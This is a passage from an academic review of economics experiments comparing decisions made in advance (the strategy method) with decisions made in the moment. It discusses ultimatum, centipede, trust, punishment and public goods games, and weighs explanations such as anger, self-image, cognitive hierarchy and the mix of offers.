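In the last row of the table, her choices match even though she gets angry and her self-image affects her plan. So an experiment that finds no difference between the methods doesn't rule out either influence.

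The reversal also requires her to underestimate her anger. If she had foreseen the full 3 dollars of satisfaction at a 50 percent chance, refusing would have been worth 0.50 + 1.50 = 2 dollars in advance, more than the expected cost of 1 dollar, and she would have refused under both methods. Chen and Schonger make a similar point with a player who shares her money with someone who praises a group she supports and keeps it all from someone who condemns the group. This player's feelings determine what she does, but the two methods agree because those feelings depend on what actually happens and she takes them fully into account when she plans.

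Chen and Schonger think the closest economic parallel outside the laboratory is drafting a contract, when the parties must consider every contingency although only some will occur. A shop owner might likewise enjoy writing a strict refund rule for dishonest customers, partly because few are likely to turn up.

### How the list of plans can change expectations

Both explanations so far are about what people want. In a centipede game, the methods can also produce different choices from players who care only about money. The player whose turn it is can stop and take the larger of two amounts, or continue. In one version with six turns, which Hu and colleagues used with rescaled payoffs, the players receive the following amounts:

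| The game stops at | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 (first player) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Turn 2 (second player) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Turn 3 (first player) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Turn 4 (second player) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Turn 5 (first player) | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Turn 6 (second player) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Nobody stops | 5.8 | 4.8 |

At turn 6, the second player gets 5.0 by stopping and 4.8 by continuing. The first player can foresee that the second will stop, and so should stop at turn 5 for 4.2 rather than continue and get 4.0. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so standard theory predicts that the first player stops immediately. Both players would earn much more if they kept going, and in experiments most pairs continue for at least a few turns in games where the total grows.

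Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, proposed a model of why people continue and why the method might matter. They call it the dynamic cognitive hierarchy, and it works as follows:

1. Players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level-0 players choose at random.
2. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and makes the best reply. A level-2 player assumes that the others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on.
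3. Each player knows the relative numbers of the lower levels but wrongly believes that nobody else reasons as far as she does.
4. As the game goes on, players use each other's moves to update their beliefs about who they are facing.

A level-0 player, who chooses at random, behaves differently depending on how the method lists the options. Under direct response, the player tosses a coin at each turn. Under the full strategy method, a player with three turns has eight possible plans. The player stops at the first turn in four of them, at the second in two, at the third in one, and never in one. Picking one of the eight at random therefore gives the same chances as tossing coins. The reduced strategy method offers only four options, which are to stop at the first, second or third turn, or never. Picking one of these at random gives a one in four chance of stopping at the first turn, instead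 of one in two.

More sophisticated players take this into account. Suppose a level-2 first player is deciding whether to stop at turn 5. By continuing, she loses 0.2 if her opponent then stops and gains 1.6 if he doesn't, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance that he continues is above 0.2 ÷ 1.8, or one in nine. A level-1 opponent will certainly stop at turn 6, so she gains only if he is level 0. Hu and colleagues estimated an average level of 1.25 from a pilot study. With this average and the model's usual assumption about how levels are distributed, she starts out believing that the chance he is level 0 is four in nine and the chance he is level 1 is five in nine.

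By turn 5, her opponent has continued twice. Under direct response, a level-0 player does this a quarter of the time and a level-1 player always does, so she lowers her estimate of the chance that he is level 0 to one in six. Only a level-0 player would continue again, and he would do so half the time, so the chance that her opponent continues is one in twelve. This is too low, so she stops. Under the reduced method, a level-0 player gets past his first two turns half the time. Continuing twice is therefore weaker evidence that her opponent is level 1, and she puts the chance that he is level 0 at two in seven. The chance that he continues again is then one in seven, which is high enough that she plans to continue.

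Higher-level players expect this and adjust their plans. Lin and Palfrey proved that in a broad class of these games, players at every level should stop at least as early under direct response as under the reduced method, whatever the mix of levels. The model predicts the same behaviour under the full method as under direct response. If there were hardly any level-0 players, the difference between the reduced method and the other two would almost disappear.

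The model's weak point is its assumption that random players are equally likely to choose any option on a form. Confused people may not choose that way, and more sophisticated players may not expect them to. Lin and Palfrey defend the assumption as simple, neutral and applicable to any game. It also allows a clear test, because the model predicts that shortening the list of options will change behaviour even when everyone decides in advance.

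### The centipede experiments

Hu and colleagues ran this test with 192 participants at two California universities, each of whom played six centipede games under all three methods. They recorded the turn on which each game ended, from 1 to 6, or 7 if nobody stopped. To compare the methods, they calculated where the written plans would have led if each person had faced the same partner as under direct response. Games ended at 4.00 on average under the reduced method, significantly later than the 3.86 under both direct response and the full method.

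The difference is small, about a seventh of a turn, and was clearer in some games than in others. The reduced method produced significantly later endings than direct response only in the two games where the total payoff stayed constant. In one of these, 36 percent of pairs stopped at the first turn under both direct response and the full method, compared with 21 percent under the reduced method. The reduced method produced significantly later endings than the full method in only one game, where the average was 4.91 under the reduced method and 4.31 under the full method.

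Full plans differed significantly from direct response only in the other constant-total game, a result contrary to the model's prediction. Its average ending was 1.51 under the full method and 1.23 under direct response. The order of play complicates comparisons with direct response, because participants always used that method last, after practising by planning their moves in 12 games without feedback. The comparison between full and reduced plans is less affected by order, because half the sessions used each order.

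The model predicted the size of the effects less well. Hu and colleagues had used their pilot to choose three games in which they expected a large difference between reduced plans and direct response, and three in which they expected a small one. The average difference was 0.12 turns in the first group and 0.17 in the second, so the effects expected to be large were no larger than those expected to be small.

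They suspected that ordinary mistakes were also involved. In quantal response models, people choose better options more often but not always, and they make more mistakes when mistakes cost less. Suppose that continuing at turn 6 would cost a player 1 dollar, but the game has only a 5 percent chance of getting that far. The mistake costs 5 cents on average if the player decides in advance, but the whole dollar if the player decides after reaching turn 6. People should therefore make more mistakes about unlikely cases when they decide in advance, and players who expect such mistakes have more reason to continue. A model that combined mistakes with levels of reasoning fitted the data better than levels alone under every method. For the full method, however, a model in which players make mistakes but correctly expect each other's behaviour fitted about equally well.

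Hu and colleagues designed their study partly to explain the results of *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games* (García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, 2020). That experiment compared direct response with reduced plans in four centipede games, using different people for each method. Behaviour differed significantly between the methods in two of the games, and in both, people stopped earlier under direct response.

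Lin and Palfrey reanalysed these data, using only the first round of direct response so that learning would not affect the comparison. Their model predicted earlier stopping under direct response in three of the four games. The evidence for this was clear in two (p = 0.001 and 0.003) and weak in the third (p = 0.084). In the fourth game, where the model made no firm prediction, they found no significant difference. These results are encouraging for the model, but they developed the explanation when the results were already available.

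Chen and Schonger interpret the same experiment differently. They point out that the two methods gave different results in the games where the players had symmetric incentives. They suggest the symmetry may have made it easier for players to consider why the other person was continuing, so outcomes that never happened mattered more. García-Pola's team didn't use full plans, so their data can't show whether the shortened list caused the difference. The list explanation has some support outside centipede games. Lin (2024) tested two strategically equivalent versions of the dirty-faces game, in which players try to work out something about themselves from what others do. The results agreed with the model's prediction.

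### How to tell the explanations apart

People make both full and reduced plans before anything has happened, so anger at a real move cannot explain a difference between them. But in the ultimatum game, a form with a row for every offer contains no duplicate plans to merge, so Lin and Palfrey's model predicts the same choices whether responders decide in advance or after seeing the offer. If responders still reject more low offers under one method, something else must explain the difference, such as anger, self-image or mistakes.

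Researchers could separate anger from self-image by changing how likely a low offer is and telling responders the odds. If self-image matters in the way Chen and Schonger describe, people should plan more refusals as the low offer becomes less likely, because each planned refusal costs them less on average. If anger matters, the main change should be under direct response, where a low offer is more disappointing when it is rarer. Mistakes would also become more common in plans for unlikely offers, but some people who would normally refuse should write "accept", just as some who would normally accept should write "refuse".

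Making responders wait before they answer would be another test. If angry responders refuse more often in the moment than in advance, the wait should bring their choices closer to their plans. The wait should have little effect on a responder who planned to refuse for the sake of her self-image, since accepting the real offer still gets her the full 2 dollars.

Researchers can also draw people's attention to the answers that may never take effect. If people care about these answers, the reminder should widen the gap between the methods. Chen and Schonger (2020), in *A Theory of Experiments*, report that the gap widened in an ultimatum game when they drew more attention to such motives. That supports their explanation, but a reminder about unfair offers could also make people angrier, so it would be better to combine it with a waiting period. Researchers should also vary the chance of a low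 offer, because anger and self-image can cancel out at one probability and produce a large difference at another.

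## Punishment and refusal: results in opposite directions

Anger would make people refuse unfair offers more often in the moment than in advance, while concern for their self-image could make them refuse more often in advance. Experimenters have found both patterns, sometimes in the same game.

### Less punishment in advance

Brandts and Charness, in *Truth or Consequences* (2003), had 212 people in Berkeley play a game in which one player could lie to the other. The sender first told the receiver whether he would take a fair action or a selfish one, and then both players chose their actions at the same time. If the sender was selfish and the receiver made the choice nearly all receivers made, he got 12 units and she got 3, with each unit worth $1.50. She could then punish him by paying 1 unit to reduce his payoff by 10.

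Under the strategy method, receivers decided whether to punish after reading the sender's message but before learning what he had done. When the sender had promised to be fair, 19 of 69 receivers (28 percent) planned to punish a selfish action, compared with 5 of 40 (12 percent) when he had announced the selfish action. Under direct response, 9 of 16 receivers (56 percent) punished a sender who had lied, and 6 of 22 (27 percent) punished one who had been honest. Lying roughly doubled the punishment rate under both methods, and the rates were about twice as high under direct response.

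Across honest and dishonest senders combined, 22 percent of receivers chose to punish when deciding in advance, compared with 39 percent when deciding in the moment. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 percent of the time. The combined figures understate the difference because a larger share of the advance decisions were about liars. With the same share of liars, the in-the-moment rate would have been about 46 percent. But the in-the-moment figures come from only 38 receivers.

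Brosig, Weimann and Yang (2003), in *The Hot Versus Cold Effect in a Simple Bargaining Experiment*, varied the price of punishment. After a selfish first move, the first mover would get 10 German marks and the responder 7. In the cheap version, the responder could pay 2 marks to turn the first mover's gain of 10 into a loss of 4. According to the survey by Brandts and Charness, 42 percent of responders did this under direct response, and nobody planned to do it under the strategy method. In the expensive version, the same punishment cost the responder 7 marks, and few people punished under either method.

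In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2005), participants played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of three and could then pay to reduce each other's earnings. Each token spent punishing a defector took 2.5 tokens from him. About 70 percent of cooperators punished defectors under each method, but the punishments were almost twice as large under direct response (p = 0.018).

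The cooperators in the two groups may have been different kinds of people, which weakens that comparison. In the direct-response sessions 77 percent of participants cooperated, but only 61 percent did under the strategy method. Defectors showed the opposite pattern, as 34 percent planned to punish cooperators under the strategy method and 17 percent did so under direct response. There were only 23 defectors in the direct-response sessions, so this difference could easily be chance.

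The ultimatum game provides weaker evidence. In the experiment by Güth, Huck and Müller, responders rejected 44 percent of unequal offers under direct response and 30 percent under the strategy method. However, the difference between the methods was not significant within any single version of the game, and the timing of the moves also differed.

Oxoby and McLeish (2004), in *Sequential decision and strategy vector methods in ultimatum bargaining*, concluded that the methods differed little. Their responders accepted 81.5 percent of offers under the strategy method and 76.7 percent under direct response. But Brandts and Charness saw large differences for small offers in one of the paper's graphs. About half of responders accepted an offer of 3 out of 10 in advance, compared with slightly more than 10 percent in the moment. In advance, 39 percent accepted an offer of 2 and 37 percent accepted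 an offer of 1, while in the moment no one accepted either. The paper doesn't give the data needed to test these differences. Few proposers make such low offers, so the direct-response figures may come from only a handful of people.

Brandts and Charness point out that all five of these studies found more punishment under direct response. If each study were equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 32. All five would agree in either direction one time in 16, so by that measure the agreement is weaker evidence. Aina and colleagues later added a sixth result in the same direction. Their responders rejected a greedy offer more often after seeing it than when they decided in advance.

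### More refusal in advance

Chen and Schonger found the opposite in three experiments. They ran the first on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Proposers divided 50 cents with 78 responders and didn't know which method the responders would use, so the method couldn't affect the offers. Under direct response, 92 percent accepted, compared with about 72 percent under the strategy method. Adjusted for offer size, the gap was 22 percentage points.

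Chen and Schonger then had 418 people in a laboratory in Magdeburg play the ultimatum game for 1 euro. Some responders saw the offer before they answered, some gave an answer for each of the 11 possible offers, and some stated only the lowest offer they would accept. After adjusting for the size of the offer, responders who decided in advance were 18 percentage points less likely to accept than those who saw the offer first. When the instructions called the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "responder", the gap was 27 points.

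The analysis behind these two figures includes 3,156 answers, but 209 responders with 11 answers each could supply at most 2,299, so it seems to count some answers more than once. It also doesn't appear to allow for the fact that answers from the same responder are related. Both problems would make the results seem more certain than they are.

In the third experiment, 585 people in Hamburg played a three-person prisoner's dilemma much like the one Falk and colleagues used. Each player started with 100 points and could put 20 into a joint project. Players could then deduct up to 21 points from each of the others, but they lost one of their own points for every point they deducted. With neutral instructions, people who decided in advance deducted 1.1 points more on average than those who decided in the moment.

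Chen and Schonger warn that this average is slightly misleading. People who decided in advance also had to say what they would do if both of the others defected, which rarely happened under direct response, so Chen and Schonger compared only contributors who faced one defector and one other contributor. Those who decided in advance still deducted 1.3 points more on average. The two groups were about equally likely to deduct something, but among people who did, those who decided in advance deducted about 6 points more. Falk and colleagues had also found that the method changed the size of punishments but not the number of people who punished. In their experiment, however, punishments were larger when people decided in the moment.

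Comparisons across many ultimatum experiments also show that responders refuse more often when they decide in advance. In *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) collected 75 results from 37 papers and found that responders were less willing to accept offers under the strategy method, although proposers offered more. Chen and Schonger, who describe this analysis as covering 66 studies, put the reduction in acceptance at 13 percent.

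In their own analysis of 50 experiments, Chen and Schonger found that acceptance was 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method. The gap fell to 10 points when they gave larger studies more weight, and to 9 points, no longer significant, when they weighted studies by citations. Only 6 strategy-method experiments reported an acceptance rate. The studies also differed in their participants, stakes and countries, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to a method.

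### How the mix of offers can reverse the average

Suppose that people who see a low offer get angry and nearly always refuse it, while people who see a fair offer nearly always take the money. When they decide in advance, they distinguish less sharply between the two. The following acceptance rates are invented to show what would happen:

| | In the moment | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Low offers accepted | 10 percent | 50 percent |
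| Fair offers accepted | 95 percent | 80 percent |
| Average if 80 percent of offers are fair | 78 percent | 74 percent |
| Average if 80 percent of offers are low | 27 percent | 56 percent |

People seem to refuse slightly more in advance if most offers are fair, and far more in the moment if most are low. The responders behave the same way in both cases, and only the offers differ. The average refusal rates in advance and in the moment are equal when about 73 percent of the offers are fair. A shop owner could be misled in the same way by comparing the refusal rate under a written refund policy with the rate under case-by-case review, if the two periods brought different customers.

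The method can change the mix of first-mover choices that responders face. First movers in the experiment by Brosig and colleagues chose the selfish action somewhat more often when the responder would decide in the moment (direct response), even though responders used cheap punishment more often in that condition. Proposers in Magdeburg, who knew which method the responder would use, offered slightly less under direct response, but the difference wasn't significant.

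Averaging over every row of the strategy-method form creates a more serious problem. For example, a responder in Magdeburg who accepts 30 cents or more under either method would accept 8 of the 11 offers on the form, or 73 percent. Under direct response, more than 80 percent of offers were 40 or 50 cents, so she would probably receive one of these and accept it. A group of people like her would accept 73 percent of offers in advance and nearly all offers in the moment, even though their minimum was the same under both methods. The actual average for advance answers with neutral wording was about 71 percent.

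Chen and Schonger adjusted for the size of the offer by assuming that each additional 10 cents raises acceptance by the same amount. This doesn't solve the problem, because most responders switch from "reject" to "accept" at a particular offer. A better check is to compare answers to the same offer. When Chen and Schonger looked only at 40-cent offers and used one answer from each pair of players, every responder accepted under direct response, and significantly fewer accepted when deciding in advance. So the difference does seem to be real for offers that are only a little unfair.

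That result is compatible with Oxoby and McLeish's graph for very low offers. In Magdeburg, acceptance rose with the size of the offer more than twice as fast under direct response as when responders decided in advance. The lines that Chen and Schonger fitted to their neutral sessions cross between 30 and 40 cents. Responders were more likely to refuse in the moment below that point and in advance above it, as in the invented example. But few people received very low offers, so the lower end of the direct-response line is uncertain.

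The mix of offers can't explain why the online experiment shows the opposite pattern from Magdeburg. Online, advance answers depended more on the size of the offer than answers in the moment did, and the gap between the methods was largest for the lowest offers. For an offer of 10 cents out of 50, the fitted acceptance rates are about 84 percent in the moment and 38 percent in advance. The evidence for this pattern is weak (p < 0.1), with only 78 responders.

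The mix of cases may also have exaggerated the difference that Falk and colleagues found. Most people in their direct-response sessions cooperated, so a cooperator who met a defector usually met only one. In Hamburg, people punished a lone defector more heavily than they punished each of two defectors. If Falk's strategy-method average gave a lot of weight to cases with two defectors, that alone would make the punishment look milder.

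### Asking for a minimum or for every answer

Asking responders only for the lowest offer they would accept may make them sound tougher. Brandts and Charness describe an experiment by Blount and Bazerman with a $10 ultimatum game. People who named a minimum gave a median of $5.00 and a mean of $4.00. People who considered a series of specific offers would accept much less, with a median minimum of $2.50 and a mean of $2.33. The specific offers were hypothetical, so the experiment didn't compare the strategy method with direct response.

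Someone who is asked for the lowest offer she would accept may think about what she deserves, while someone looking at a specific offer has to choose between that amount and nothing. This could help explain why the comparisons across studies found less acceptance under the strategy method, since 12 of the 16 strategy-method experiments that Chen and Schonger collected asked for a minimum.

Whether responders named a minimum or answered for every offer explains little of what the paper's own experiments found. In Magdeburg, acceptance was only about 4 points lower among responders who named a minimum. In the neutral sessions, after adjusting for offer size, acceptance was still 16 points lower among responders who answered for every offer than among those who responded directly. The online responders also answered for every offer, and they refused more often in advance.

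### The price of punishing

The studies with more punishment in the moment tend to be those where punishment did a lot of damage for little money.

| Experiment | Target's loss for each unit the punisher pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brandts and Charness, lying | 10 | More people punished in the moment |
| Brosig and colleagues, cheap version | 7 | More people punished in the moment |
| Falk and colleagues | 2.5 | Larger punishments in the moment |
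| Brosig and colleagues, expensive version | 2 | Little punishment under either method |
| Chen and Schonger, Hamburg | 1 | Larger punishments in advance |

Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game also costs the responder money. A responder who refuses 2 dollars out of 10 takes 8 dollars from the proposer, or 4 for each dollar she gives up. If she refuses 4 dollars, the proposer loses 6, or 1.50 for each dollar she gives up. Refusing a very low offer is therefore a cheaper way to punish than refusing a moderate one. This matches the results for 20 percent offers in Oxoby and McLeish's graph and for 40 percent offers in Magdeburg.

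Two influences could plausibly explain why people punish more in the moment when the price is low and more in advance when it is high. A high price should deter people less in advance, when they may never have to pay it. Anger adds to punishment in the moment, and people may indulge it mainly when punishing is cheap.

Falk and colleagues found that people who planned their punishments under the strategy method were not very sensitive to the price. In a version with a higher price, where each token spent took only one token from the target, the share of cooperators who punished defectors fell only from 68.5 to 59.6 percent. Those who punished spent about 2.5 times as much as punishers did at the lower price, so defectors lost nearly the same amount. But the researchers didn't run this version under direct response, so we can't tell whether the higher price would have discouraged people more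 in the moment.

Brosig and colleagues tested cheap and expensive punishment with both methods, and their results support only half of the explanation. Cheap punishment was more common when people decided in the moment, but expensive punishment was not more common when they decided in advance. The online ultimatum game is also a problem for the explanation, because the gap between the methods was largest for low offers, where refusing cost the responder the least relative to the proposer's loss.

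The size of the stakes may matter as much as the ratio. In Hamburg, 5 points were worth 1 cent, so even the largest deduction cost the punisher only about 4 cents, while a receiver in Berkeley gave up $1.50 to punish a liar. To isolate the effect of price, researchers would need to vary it within one game while keeping the stakes and wording the same, and compare the methods for identical cases.

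### The effect of wording

The words "dictator" and "subject" widened the gap in Magdeburg by 9 points, but the evidence is weak (p < 0.1). With the emotive words, responders who saw the offer were about 7 points more likely to accept, and those who decided in advance were about 2 points less likely. Neither change was clearly different from zero. If the words were supposed to make responders angry, it is also strange that they would make those who had just received an offer more willing to accept it.

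In Hamburg, Chen and Schonger changed the word "group" to "team" and the background colour from purple to red. They expected this to make the situation more emotional too, but here the gap became smaller. Among people who deducted something, those who decided in advance deducted 5.9 points more in the neutral version and only about 1 point more in the emotive version (p < 0.05 for the change). Chen and Schonger take both results as evidence that small changes in presentation can affect the two methods differently. That seems fair, but since the gap widened in one game and narrowed in the other, we can't use these results to predict the direction of the effect in a new study.

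Wording is also unlikely to explain why Falk and colleagues found harsher punishment in the moment. They avoided words such as "punishment" and asked people to assign "deduction points". Chen and Schonger's neutral sessions in Hamburg used similarly plain language.

### Threats that people plan but may not carry out

Game theorists call a threat incredible if whoever makes it would be worse off carrying it out. In 1994 Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson tested whether people are more likely to make such threats when they see a game as a table of plans and payoffs than when they see it as a tree showing the moves in order. In their simplest game, one player had a safe option and the other had an incredible threat. Brandts and Charness report that people were much more likely to use the threat, or to fear it, when they saw the table.

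The table may hide the moment when a player would have to carry out the threat. In a tree, she can see that the damage would already be done by then and that she would gain nothing by punishing. In a table, the threat is one of several plans, and it looks good against an opponent who gives in. The effect was much weaker or absent in two more complex games. When the researchers kept the tree and changed only whether people decided in advance, they found no difference in the simple game. How the plans were displayed therefore seems to have mattered more than when people decided.

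People may also fail to carry out a harsh plan that someone else suggested. Offerman, Potters and Verbon ran a game between generations in which some people adopted the strict rule the researchers recommended, then cooperated when it required them to defect.

This leniency cost players money. A player who cooperated earned 50 units if the next player also cooperated and 15 if the next player defected. Defecting would have earned her 70 or 30, so she gave up 20 or 15 units by ignoring the rule. In the other experiments, lenient people saved money, so we can't easily tell whether they were being kind or thrifty. Here, a player who wanted only money would have followed the harsh rule.

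Some of these players may have disliked the rule from the start and copied it because the researchers seemed to know best. Others may have agreed with it until they had to apply it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could recommend a strict rule to some people and a forgiving one to others. If people drift back to their own preferences, some of those given the forgiving rule should be harsher than they planned. If applying a rule makes people more lenient, those who depart from either rule should be more lenient than they planned.

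## Trust, reciprocity and cooperation

Deciding in advance may also change how people respond to kindness. In a trust game, the responder can share the money gained from the first mover's trust or keep it all. Experimenters disagree about whether deciding this in advance affects how much she shares.

In *The strategy method lowers measured trustworthy behavior*, Casari and Cason (2009) found that the strategy method had a large effect in a very simple trust game, which Brandts and Charness describe in their survey. Each player started with 10 units, and the first mover could pass all 10 or nothing. If the first mover passed them, the responder received 50. Responders returned 12.6 units on average under direct response and 7.4 under the strategy method (p = 0.026). The share of responders who returned nothing was 50 percent higher when they decided in advance.

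On average, the first mover gained 2.6 units by trusting someone who decided in the moment and lost 2.6 by trusting someone who decided in advance. Yet first movers trusted about as much under both methods. Either they didn't expect the method to matter, or they weren't thinking mainly about the money.

In an experiment Solnick published in 2007, the method made almost no difference to how much responders returned on average. First movers wrote down how much of their 10 dollars to send. Responders who saw the amount returned an average of 29.6 percent, and those who answered for each of the 11 possible amounts returned 30.8 percent. These averages could hide differences at particular amounts. In the direct-response group, only one first mover sent 4 dollars and none sent 9, which is too few to compare the methods at those amounts.

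Solnick also had some pairs exchange actual dollar bills. Responders in those pairs returned less than half the share that responders returned in the written versions. This suggests that making a situation more vivid, here by having people handle real money, does not always make them kinder.

Chen and Schonger also ran a trust game, and their responders returned about three times as much under direct response as under the strategy method. This supports Casari and Cason's result, although we can't tell from a ratio how much money people gave up.

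### Why the trust games disagree

Casari and Cason suggested that people may understand a game better when they respond to a real move. Solnick's stakes were higher, which may have given participants more reason to work out the rules under either method. But Casari and Cason's game was simpler, because their responders planned for only two cases while Solnick's planned for 11. If confusion caused the difference, it should have been a bigger problem in Solnick's game, unless the higher stakes made up for the extra cases.

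*Measuring Trust* (2009) provides a little evidence against the stakes explanation. It tested a common experimental measure of trust on nationally representative data and found that neither the stakes nor the strategy method affected it much. But trust is the first mover's decision, and the disagreement is about how responders behave.

The number of cases may matter more. In 13 of the 29 comparisons surveyed by Brandts and Charness, people planned for at most two cases, and all four clear differences came from this group. Of the 16 comparisons with three or more cases, 10 found no difference and 6 had mixed results. This is surprising, because fewer cases should be easier to imagine. Punishment may also explain part of the pattern, since it was involved in two of the four clear differences. However, Chen and Schonger later found a clear difference in an ultimatum game with 11 possible offers.

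A long response form might itself encourage reciprocity. A responder who fills in 11 rows sees the first mover's generosity rise step by step, and may find it natural to return a little more in each row. Casari and Cason's responders saw only two cases, one where the first mover passed nothing and one where the first mover passed everything. Experimenters could test whether the form's length matters by letting first movers pass any amount from 0 to 10 and varying how many of those amounts responders have to plan for, while keeping the stakes the same.

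Comparing separate experiments can't easily show which of these explanations is right. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, combined 84 versions of the trust game and found that differences in experimental procedure accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how trustworthy responders were. Casari and Cason's experiment differed from Solnick's in several ways, any of which could have affected the results.

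### Cooperation in a single round

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player has only two cases to plan for. In 2000, Brandts and Charness tested this game and Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both players. They compared deciding in advance with deciding in the moment, and found no significant difference in three comparisons of second players' responses and two of first players' choices (the lowest p-value was 0.26). So having only two cases isn't enough to make the two methods give different results.

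Casari and Cason's responders, though, chose how much to return, while players in these games could only cooperate or defect. Someone who feels slightly less generous when deciding in advance may return 8 units instead of 12, but still cooperate when the only alternative is to defect. Experiments with two options could therefore miss small changes in generosity.

Büchner and colleagues did let people choose amounts, in a game where winners could give money to losers. Each of three players had a two-thirds chance of winning a sum of money. Some players decided before the draw how much they would give to one or two losers if they won, and others decided after learning that they had won. The gifts were about the same in both groups, so knowing they had won didn't make players less generous.

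Anwar and colleagues ran a five-person prisoner's dilemma in 2025 and also found no significant difference between the two methods. The 85 participants played 10 rounds under the strategy method, counted zeros in grids of numbers, and then played 10 rounds under direct response. The researchers compared each direct decision with what the same person had planned for that situation. People cooperated in 45.9 percent of the 850 direct decisions and in 43.2 percent of the matching plans (p = 0.236).

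The method had little chance to affect choices in this game. Anwar and colleagues classified 48 percent of participants as free riders, who defect whatever the others do. In the advance answers, cooperation also didn't depend significantly on how many of the two previous players had cooperated. If people make the same choice in every case, imagining the case instead of seeing it won't change what they choose.

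### Plans and expectations in public goods games

Members of a group often contribute to a common fund without knowing what the others will give. Researchers can still compare these contributions with advance plans if they ask each person what she expects. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, did this with 140 students in Zurich. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and earned

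20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

Contributing a token therefore lowered a member's own earnings by 0.6 tokens but raised the group's total earnings by 0.6. Each student filled in the 21-row table of planned contributions described earlier. They also played 10 rounds in changing groups and in each round stated how much they expected the others to give. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the 10 rounds. If a student wrote in the table that she would give 6 tokens when the others gave 10, and she expected them to give 10 in a particular round, her predicted contribution for that round was 6.

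About 55 percent of the students were conditional cooperators, who planned to give more when others gave more, and 23 percent were free riders, who planned to give nothing whatever others gave. The tables' predictions were significantly related to what people actually gave. But contributions rose more steeply with what people expected others to give than the tables predicted, so Fischbacher and Gächter concluded that the tables understate how strongly cooperation depends on those expectations.

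Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) again compared the same people's plans with their contributions in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*. Those whose tables identified them as conditional cooperators also behaved that way when they played, and free riders gave less than everyone else. Most of the inconsistent behaviour came in the first part of the experiment, which fits the suggestion that plans and choices become more alike with practice.

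These tables also predict behaviour in much larger groups. *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size* (Gächter and Marino Fages, 2023) reports two studies with more than 2,100 people in groups of 3, 9 or 30. Participants filled in a table and then made a single contribution without knowing what the others gave. Their tables, combined with what they expected others to give, predicted contributions in every version of the game.

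Their experiment also addresses the worry that people answer carelessly when a plan will probably never take effect. Under the usual payment rule, the experimenter applies only one member's table, so in a group of 30 each table has a 1 in 30 chance of counting. Gächter and Marino Fages compared this with a rule that gave the table and the ordinary contribution an equal chance of counting, whatever the group's size. The proportions of conditional cooperators and free riders were very similar under both rules.

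### Matching others or giving half

Plans can identify cooperative people yet understate how much they will give. *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021) reports an experiment in which almost 1,100 people in Germany played a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player had 10 euros and could transfer any part of it to the other, and the experimenters doubled each transfer. Participants stated how much they expected the other player to transfer, chose their own transfer, and then filled in a table showing how much they would transfer in response to each whole-euro amount. They transferred 5.94 euros on average, more than the 4.72 euros predicted from their tables and expectations.

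Free riders transferred about what their tables predicted. So did conditional cooperators who expected the other player to transfer more than half. The difference between predicted and actual transfers came mainly from conditional cooperators who expected between 2 and 5 euros. Someone who expected 3 euros might write "3" in the table's row for 3 euros but transfer 5 when she didn't know what the other player would do.

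Columbus and Böhm think the table changes which social norm people apply. Giving half seems fair when people know nothing about the other player's choice, but matching seems fair once the table lists the other player's possible transfers. They tested this by asking a new group how appropriate various transfers would be, with a bonus for participants who gave the most common rating. Among the 148 people in the analysis, the transfer rated most appropriate was half when the other player's choice was unknown, and a matching amount when it was specified.

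This explains the pattern better than a general cooling of emotions, which wouldn't obviously affect only people with low expectations. Similarly, a shop owner who writes separate instructions for polite and rude customers might end up repaying each in kind, even though the owner would otherwise treat customers fairly without thinking about how they had behaved.

However, this comparison and the ones in public goods games differ from the usual test of the strategy method, because people who made the ordinary choice never saw what the others had done. In each row of a table, participants state what they would do if they knew the other player's transfer. Columbus and Böhm's participants were far from knowing it, and the range they expected was more than 5 euros wide on average. People may give more when they are unsure, perhaps because they don't want to be less generous than someone who turns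 out to be kind. Participants also always chose their transfer before they filled in the table, so some may have felt they had already been generous enough. To separate these influences, experimenters could add a group that sees the other player's actual transfer before responding.

### Plans for many rounds

In repeated games, a complete plan quickly becomes too long to write. Each round of a prisoner's dilemma can end in four ways, so a complete plan for 10 rounds has to cover

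1 + 4 + 16 + ... + 4⁹ = 349,525

possible histories. A player can leave out histories that her own plan rules out, but that still leaves 1,023. Experimenters therefore ask for a plan for one round at a time or for a general rule.

Reuben and Suetens took the first approach in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random ending. Second players stated in advance what they would do in each of four cases, depending on whether the first player cooperated or defected and whether it was the last round. In another version, players learned whether it was the last round before they chose, and in a third, the second player also saw the first player's move. Cooperation was almost identical in all three (p = 0.992). This strongly supports equivalence, because the last round removes a selfish reason to cooperate, which is to keep the other player cooperating, and people seem to have anticipated how that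 would affect them.

Kübler and Müller's price-setting game gave a different result. In each of 15 rounds, the second firm either saw the first firm's price before responding or stated a response to every possible price. When the same two firms kept meeting, prices were lower under direct response. High prices benefit both firms, so people cooperated more when they decided in advance. One possible reason is that listing responses makes a firm consider what to do if its rival keeps prices high, and it may notice that matching a high price is profitable over time. A firm that sees only one price may be more tempted to undercut it. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

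Murphy, Rapoport and Parco found the opposite in a game where three people watched a payoff grow for up to 45 seconds and each wanted to be the one to stop it. People cooperated more, by letting the payoff grow, when they decided in the moment than when they decided in advance. The comparison is imperfect because it matched rounds 31 to 60 of one experiment with rounds 61 to 90 of another, so the two groups had different amounts of practice. The researchers saw no reason to think 30 more rounds would have changed the strategy-method results.

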